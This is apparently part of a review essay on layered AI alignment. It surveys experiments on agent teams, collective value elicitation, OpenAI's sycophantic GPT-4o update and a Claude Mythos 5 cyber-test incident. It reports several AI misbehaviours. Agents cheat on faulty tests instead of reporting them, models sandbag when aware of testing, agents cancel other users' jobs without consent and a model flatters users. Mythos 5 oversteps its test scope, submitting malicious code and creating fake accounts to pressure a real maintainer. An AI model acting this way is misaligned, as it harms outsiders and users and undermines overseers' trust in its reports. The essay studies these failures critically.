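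### Hallucination, scheming and awareness of tests

Jha and colleagues wanted researchers to test whether reducing hallucination helps models scheme, and whether knowing more about their own situation helps models underperform on safety tests. No one seems to have published a direct test of either yet, but there is some related evidence.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards truthful answers and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Moderate steering raised its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 14.4% to 15.6%, while compliance rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. Stronger steering raised accuracy to 20.2% and compliance to 27.9%. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 26.1% and compliance was 74.8%.

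The researchers traced the conflict to parts of the network that affect both hallucination and refusal. They then developed a way to fine-tune the model while protecting the parts involved in refusal, which kept its safeguards without increasing hallucination. This more precise method eased the conflict between the two goals that had appeared under a cruder one.

But complying with harmful requests is different from scheming. A model that explains how to make a weapon may have no hidden goals, and a scheming model might refuse such requests to look safe. The experiment therefore supports Jha and colleagues' general claim that reducing hallucination can make a model less safe in another respect, but not their specific fear about scheming.

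On the second question, *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when given prompts designed to heighten their awareness of being tested. But in coding tasks, models sometimes wrote that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. The prompts changed the models' reasoning during the test, whereas Jha and colleagues ask about lasting knowledge that a model gains from training.

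A direct test of the first question could compare several methods that reduce hallucination by the same amount. Researchers would measure each model's ability to recognise a test, hide its reasoning and underperform on purpose, before and after training. They would also need a comparison model given the same amount of unrelated training, since any extra training might improve these abilities. If only some methods improved them, developers could choose the others, but the conflict would be harder to avoid if every method did. A small model might show no improvement because it isn't capable enough to scheme, so a reassuring result would have to be repeated on much larger models.

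## Experiments and simulations with many agents

A model can behave well on its own and still form part of a team that behaves badly. Proponents of layered programmes assume that this happens often enough to need separate work. To test the assumption, researchers can give the same task to one model and to a team of copies of that model, then compare the results. The copies have identical training, so any consistent difference must come from how the team is organised.

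### The same model alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on twelve tasks. In ten, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client whose problem came from a real American enforcement case. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, Countrywide Financial pursued that goal through discriminatory lending and paid a $335 million settlement. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

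With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters working blind also preferred the single agents' proposals, rating them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'.

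The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly did them without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but the others ignored their objections and then stopped writing to them. The rest of a team can still produce a proposal after one member refuses, whereas a single agent's refusal leaves no proposal.

The gap varied by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consulting tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the newer model improved single agents and teams equally. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a team of aligned agents is not automatically aligned.

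A follow-up with some of the same researchers gives reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem, even though the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest they will. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, running most combinations of model and team about 30 times. In the standard team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

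Both tasks forced a choice between safety and money. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to write a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least

$$27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500 = \$144{,}500,$$

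or $1,445 per patient. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than single agents. In one task, safety means the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the other, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis gap | News gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
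| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour by testing the model alone, or even by testing the team on a different task.

In these figures, the single agent's choice counts as the aligned one. That is reasonable when the alternative is letting patients die to save money, but a team that chooses differently from a single agent is not always wrong.

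### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to act less in an emergency when others are present. A coding agent that writes one module may never run the whole program on patient data. If it does, and sees the program miss cases, it may consider the repair somebody else's job. This is partly a side effect of good training, which teaches agents not to go beyond their instructions because doing so can also cause damage.

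To check this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, whether any noticed harm and whether any tried to fix it. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the five models and fell to 4 points, a drop of 84%, when the researchers controlled for these behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, an amount that could be due to chance.

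Even the 84% does not establish a cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The researchers did assign the changes to the team at random, so those results are better evidence. The table shows the average gain in safety over the standard team, in percentage points.

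| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote a safety document, which set out requirements, before dividing up the work. Together, the two measures more than closed the average gap in the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of it in the news task.

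Peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. Giving one agent both the responsibility and the authority worked much better, at least for sepsis.

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own modules. If they are right, even one gap in one task had two causes that needed different remedies.

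### How cheating spreads

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents broke an explicit rule after seeing others break it. Each programming problem had one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and mostly used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

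When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams had a shared record of their members' code, and an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some teams started cheating without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of their agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that read this statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such statement cheated in 4 of 68.

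Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, because even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. Removing rejected code from the record might prevent this, though Vaid has not tested it.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated. The same warning after acceptance left the rate at 82%. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

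Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. After three rounds, the share of other agents that cheated was 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. But on a second programming problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in 3,055 submissions, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

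The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also seems to fade when a new agent takes over. Agents who had seen one cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Most of these remedies changed the team's records and rules, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so not all Anthropic models are resistant. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once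 it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in real use.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different users who had to share something scarce. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings and with up to five models. Each agent in such a team can have direct alignment with its own user while the team serves the users badly.

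The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could send one another messages.

| What the users share | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI computing | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Limited time to test software before a release | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic, where facts about urgent patients arrive over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

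In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or made travel bookings, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

In the computing task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this.

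Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Increasing total value therefore conflicted with respecting each user's work, and engineers cannot settle which should take priority by measuring the total more accurately.

The remedies were just as varied. In the computing task, the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own, who directed the other agents. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But in the food and travel tasks, allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, the agents honoured the request in 47% of them with a lead and 46% without one. The agents had often placed the order before reading their messages, and blocking checkout until they had read them raised the figure to 73%.

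Messaging could lower success in the clinic, where Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for those that could. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, which may have been enough. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from other callers, raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

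Much of this is poor teamwork rather than bad values. The coordinator also received every user's request, an advantage it might not have outside an experiment. Rival companies, or neighbours in a dispute, may not want to confide in the same agent.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly that a failure can belong to a group and not to any of its members. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Researchers put a number in each agent's prompt, using the same number for all nine agents in some groups and different numbers in others. The two conditions used the same complete set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers sorted them into groups.

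With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when their agents shared a number and 7.25 when the agents had different numbers. The agents asked for resource A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so testing them one at a time would have found almost nothing to explain the difference. The remedy of assigning different numbers also applies only to groups, because a lone agent has no colleagues to differ from. It did not work with Claude Haiku, whose agents asked for A whatever number they had.

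### A score for misalignment in a population

If alignment depends on who is in the group, one might want to measure it for the group as a whole. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model of public controversy to do this. The agents in the group can include people, companies and AI systems. The model scores misalignment in one problem area at a time, such as grocery shopping, because two agents may agree about one thing and disagree about another.

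For $n$ agents in problem area $p$, the score is

$$M_p = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i w_j}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ measures how strongly the goals of agents $i$ and $j$ conflict, from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for incompatible ones. The weight $w_i$, also from 0 to 1, measures how much agent $i$ cares about the area. The formula reduces each pair's conflict if either agent cares little, then averages over all pairs.

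Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. Late at night, the recommender persuades the shopper to buy holiday decorations on clearance. The shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases (weight 0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the recommender maximises the value of the basket (1.0).

| Pair | Conflict | Combined weight | Product |
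|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper and retailer | 0.5 | $\sqrt{0.6\times0.7}=0.65$ | 0.32 |
| Shopper and recommender | 0.9 | $\sqrt{0.6\times1.0}=0.77$ | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | $\sqrt{0.7\times1.0}=0.84$ | 0.25 |

The products add up to 1.27, and dividing by the number of pairs, three, gives a score of 0.42. For groceries, where the recommender saves the shopper time by suggesting familiar items, the same calculation gives 0.09. The overall score is the average of the two areas, 0.26.

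The table is more useful than the overall score of 0.26. Its last row covers direct alignment, between the system and its operator, and the row above it shows a much larger conflict with someone outside the company. The overall score hides this difference and the one between groceries and decorations. The researchers assumed the conflicts and weights for illustration.

The score counts every agent equally and ignores power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. This can produce strange results. Suppose ten people are split evenly between two incompatible goals that they all care about fully. Of the 45 pairs, 25 disagree, so the score is 0.56. If a company then adds 90 AI agents that share the first goal, only 475 of 4,950 pairs disagree, and the score falls to 0.10. The people still disagree as much as before, but those with the second goal are now outnumbered 95 to 5.

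Agents can also fail by agreeing on a bad goal. If every agent in one of Vaid's teams adopted the goal of passing the test by cheating, the agents would be perfectly aligned with one another and their misalignment score would be zero. The score would reflect the failure only if the population included the person who wanted honest code, so somebody has to decide whose goals count before calculating it.

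### Großmann's chain of claims

Großmann argues that success at one level of alignment does not guarantee success at the next. People may fail to agree on a stable target. Even if they agree, developers may be unable to build a system that reliably meets the target, or to verify that they have. A system that verifiably meets it may still contribute to harm when it interacts with other systems, people and institutions.

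Scale is one reason to doubt the second step. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail ten times a day if people used it ten million times a day. Großmann argues against the idea of a general guarantee, but he accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions and that many applications do not need perfect behaviour.

For the last step, he describes hackers who would otherwise give up on a target because its software is unfamiliar. An AI system explains the software, interprets some logs and helps adapt code. Each kind of help may be acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack feasible. AI can also make it so easy to submit comments, applications or legal filings that public bodies can no longer cope, even if nothing is wrong with any single submission.

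He also cites Shen and colleagues and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). In the conformity study, agents running on the same model repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what others had chosen. One choice was between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly split moved towards self-identification, but a large enough initial majority for the other view could lead a group to settle on it. This did not happen with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. "Misalignment" in this study means that a group departs from its own usual preference, which could sometimes be an improvement, so the result only modestly supports a claim about harm.

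Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This matters because a coder that watches a program miss dying patients and says nothing is arguably not aligned, whatever it does when working alone. On that view, the sepsis experiment exposed a fault in the individual model that earlier tests had missed. Developers could try to correct it by training models in teams, and Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats suggests that a model can resist at least some group pressure.

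That reply does not cover every case, because no agent did anything wrong in the experiment with numbers, and perhaps none would in a flood of legal filings. Some group failures come from faults in individual agents that appear only when agents interact, and better models could prevent those. Others come from how individually acceptable actions combine, and fixing them requires changing the rules or the environment.

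Better parts can still be useful without a guarantee. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, and Großmann still wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a good structure can produce reliable results from unreliable agents, as human organisations try to do. It describes a system in which the agents that check work have different information from the agents that produce it. The system enforces this separation instead of asking the agents to respect it. When given the impossible task of reviewing literature using only raw search transcripts, the system first tried to fabricate the review. Over five rounds, it moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives.

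This is thin evidence, but dividing up the information may have helped the checkers catch a fabrication, whereas dividing up the work in the consultancy led the consultants to overlook ethics. The reason may be that the checkers had a clear duty to look for problems, which the financial specialists lacked.

### Dependent layers and separate remedies

These experiments support the claim that the technical and institutional layers depend on each other. An accepted cheat in the shared record led nearly all gpt-5.6-luna agents to cheat, but no Claude Opus 5.5 agents did. The standard sepsis team was almost harmless with Sonnet 4.6 and disastrous with Mythos Preview. A company that finds a safe way to organise its agents would therefore have to retest that arrangement whenever it changes the model, and a regulator who approves a model has learned little about teams that use it. People who train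 models and people who design organisations have good reason to test their work together.

The experiments give much less support to the idea of a shared remedy. Having a lead agent helped in the experiments on sepsis and computing budgets but not in the one on food orders. Messaging helped agents share a budget but may have hurt their performance in the clinical setting. Reviewers caught nearly every instance of cheating but did not stop it from spreading. In each case, investigators had to find out what had gone wrong before they could choose a repair, as critics of a single general notion of misalignment would expect.

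This evidence also gives little support to a shared representation of values, the central idea of full-stack alignment. The closest equivalent is the safety document, which gave every coder the same account of what the system had to protect. It helped modestly alone and more when someone had authority to act on it. But it set requirements for one program, and nobody used it to interpret a user's wishes or judge a company's policy.

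All of this evidence comes from simulations with artificial tasks. The agents had no salaries, careers or shareholders, and the researchers could rewrite the rules between runs. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, could inspect and change every file, and faced nobody who stood to lose money from its decisions. A regulator usually knows less than the company it oversees, needs legal authority to demand changes, and may face lawyers and lobbyists. Paliskara and colleagues add that a safety lead may not be available when agents from different users meet in a shared workspace.

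A more realistic experiment would give the lead only the files that the coders chose to disclose, reward the coders for meeting the business goal, and let them appeal the lead's decisions. If the lead still improved safety, the comparison with a regulator would be more convincing. The checkout block may transfer more easily to real use, because a company that runs a booking platform can impose it on every agent without knowing which model the agent uses or whose interests it serves.

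## Public trials and incidents in use

Public trials and incidents provide evidence about voters, customers and bystanders, whom simulated teams do not include. In the trials, organisations asked the public how AI should behave. The incidents involved AI systems that affected people outside the laboratory.

### Moral graph elicitation

The trial closest to full-stack alignment is moral graph elicitation, which the Meaning Alignment Institute ran with support from OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three possible questions for a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework.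 The third is about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an AI system should consider when it answers. Participants often started with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asked about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person paid attention to when choosing.

The interviewer uses the answers to write a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to in a certain kind of choice. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy can go on the card, because the person cares about it for its own sake. People who use the same word for a value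 can end up with different cards. For example, one person who values honesty attends to how strong her evidence is, and another to how his listeners might misunderstand him. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it.

Participants then compare values. GPT-4 writes a story about a fictional person who switches from choosing by one value to choosing by another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser in some context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

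If most participants who judge a pair agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows make up the moral graph. To find the best value for a context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. Suppose one arrow runs from value B to value A, and another from A to value D. A and D have one incoming arrow each, but D scores higher because PageRank passes it part of A's score, which already includes part of B's. With the usual setting, which passes on 85% of a score, D gets 47% of the total, A 34% and B 18%.

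The interviews and comparisons took a median of 15 minutes. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a values card, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had a fair position relative to its neighbours. Three-quarters said they gained respect for the other participants. The final values expressed what participants cared about just as well when their opening remarks were more ideological.

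This is good evidence that people can recognise their own values in a structured record, at least in the United States. The evidence that the graph identifies wiser values is weaker, because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Writing stories in both directions for the same pair of values could test whether participants also approve of the reverse change.

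Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants chose cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from their own 38.2% of the time. These figures may overstate how well values generalise, because the software selected cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value and so had already removed many that might have seemed irrelevant.

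Klingefjord and colleagues treated women who had had or considered an abortion as experts on the abortion question. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers see this as a way to find expertise without naming experts beforehand. But whoever chooses between PageRank and votes can affect which values win, and the expert value came from only about 13 of 60 conversations.

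The trial did not include the technical layer. The researchers explained how developers could train a model to follow the graph but did not train one in this study. At the time, they were preparing to train one on a larger graph.

### Two trials inside AI companies

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They used Polis, an online platform that finds statements with support across different groups. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, meaning a list of principles, and trained a model on it. Anthropic reported that this model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias. It later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution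 it used for Claude 3.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the winning statements, such as "The AI should be fun," were too vague to guide a model. They ran two Polis exercises of their own on comparable samples, and participants rated moral graph elicitation higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy they compared. But they were comparing their own method with a rival, and they measured how participants felt about the process rather than how a model behaved afterwards. Anthropic's project has better evidence on behaviour because it produced a model to test.

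OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, the document that states how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

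The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for that reason rather than because of the Spec. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so they could approve of more permissive rules on erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals by running an automated search for changes that would improve agreement and by having a researcher read the participants' reasons. The researcher noticed how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the search missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

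| | Moral graph elicitation | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Interviews and judgements about wisdom | Statements and votes | Rankings and reasons |
| Result | A graph of values | A constitution | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Did anyone train a model on the result? | Not in the study | Yes | Not as part of the survey |
| Did company policy change? | No | One principle, later | Yes, according to OpenAI |
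| Layers reached | Normative, with a plan for the technical | Normative and technical | Normative and part of the institutional |

OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec, and in a later statement it still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it was investing in. The survey reached the institutional layer only by feeding into the company's procedure for changing its own rules. In both company trials, the company decided what to do with the public's answers, and the public gained no say over the company's revenue, release schedule or other products in any of the three trials. The trials are therefore evidence that normative and technical work can be combined, but they hardly test the larger ambition of changing institutions as well.

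### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Four months before publishing the survey, OpenAI found that popular approval can be misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

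OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

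An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$0.8 - 0.3w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Flattery wins once $w$ exceeds one-third, so two changes that each raise $w$ by 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately but would together produce a flatterer.

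OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

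LaCroix's three axes would help identify a bad objective, since a thumbs-up is a poor proxy for good advice, and a lack of information, since nobody was measuring sycophancy. They are less helpful for analysing the decision to release. The company heard the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. That was a failure among people, and LaCroix's definition covers only tasks that people delegate to AI.

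The full-stack account covers this step better. A user wants sound advice but gives a thumbs-up to a pleasing answer. Training turns these reactions into a reward, a trial combines reactions from more users, and managers learn that people like the new model. At each stage, the company loses the distinction between pleasing people and serving them well. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could know that flattery was wrong without a richer description of the value. It needed a test for sycophancy and a rule that failing the test would stop the release. A thick model of value could have helped to design the test.

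Edelman and colleagues would also ask about commercial incentives. OpenAI mentions none in its account, but a company's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence that such incentives played no part.

The three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish help identify failures that a test for assisting malicious users would miss. The ChatGPT update fell short of task reliability, because OpenAI had not intended the model to flatter users, and of social judiciousness, because people were asking it for deeply personal advice. These two ideals did not conflict, since making the model less sycophantic served both. The ideals do not explain how the training produced flattery, though.

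### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Out-Law reports that the maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

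Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had made them up, so it might have made an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by returning the model to just before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

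With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run, so an honest mistake cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition was far more effective than information about harm, but it did not prevent every attack.

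Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it saw that the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task. They concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect, partly because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

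Of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 attacked after stating that an attack would cause harm. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model about its values is a poor test of value alignment.

AISI's own choices contributed too. Cyber Daily reports that the institute mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they assumed alignment training made this unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

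### Diagnosing the attack

LaCroix's distinction between objectives and information is especially useful here because the attacks continued even when the experiment supplied the missing information. The model's fault therefore lies mainly in its objective. AISI did lack information, because it was not monitoring the runs closely enough to intervene. The principals axis draws attention to the maintainer, who was affected by the test without being asked. But LaCroix treats the agent as having a single objective, which does not explain why Mythos 5 gave the right answer when questioned but acted against it when working.

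An investigator following Edelman and colleagues' approach would examine the institute, AISI, as well as the model. AISI wanted to find the limits of the model's abilities, so it removed safeguards and measured success by whether the model retrieved the data. Those choices explain the model's opportunity to attack and some of the pressure to do so. Edelman and colleagues' main explanation, that institutions lose track of what people value as information passes between them, fits much less well. Mythos 5 could already state that the attack would harm a real person, and a thicker description of the maintainer's values would probably not have stopped it.

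Jha and colleagues' ideals best explain why greater ability made this failure worse. AISI was measuring a kind of task reliability, and the persistence that helps a model solve a hard problem also led the model to attack a stranger. In a wider test, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the less capable Opus 4.8. When either model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account, and a more capable model would overcome more of those obstacles.

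People who fear an AI takeover would recognise the deception, but its apparent motive was to complete an assigned task, not to gain power. The incident therefore does not fit neatly under one ideal, and classifying ideals does not help find the faults in AISI's test.

The diagnoses suggest different remedies for both incidents.

| Diagnosis | Sycophantic update | Attack on the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
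| LaCroix's axes | Give thumbs-up data less weight, measure sycophancy and consult the people affected | Retrain the model to respect limits, monitor its runs and make someone responsible for protecting outsiders |
| Full-stack account | Ask users later whether the advice helped, and make releases depend on the answers | Change the rules of testing and the model's training together |
| Three competing ideals | Report user approval, adherence to the Model Spec and social effects separately | Report success at the task and respect for its limits separately |

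OpenAI and AISI adopted parts of all three lists. OpenAI added sycophancy tests and decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good. AISI stopped enabling internet access by default, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is building real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

These repairs depend on one another. Someone has to write a sycophancy test before managers can act on it, and the test is of little use if they can ignore it. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. That protects outsiders during tests, but would not protect them if a customer connected a model with the same fault to the internet, so the model also needs retraining.

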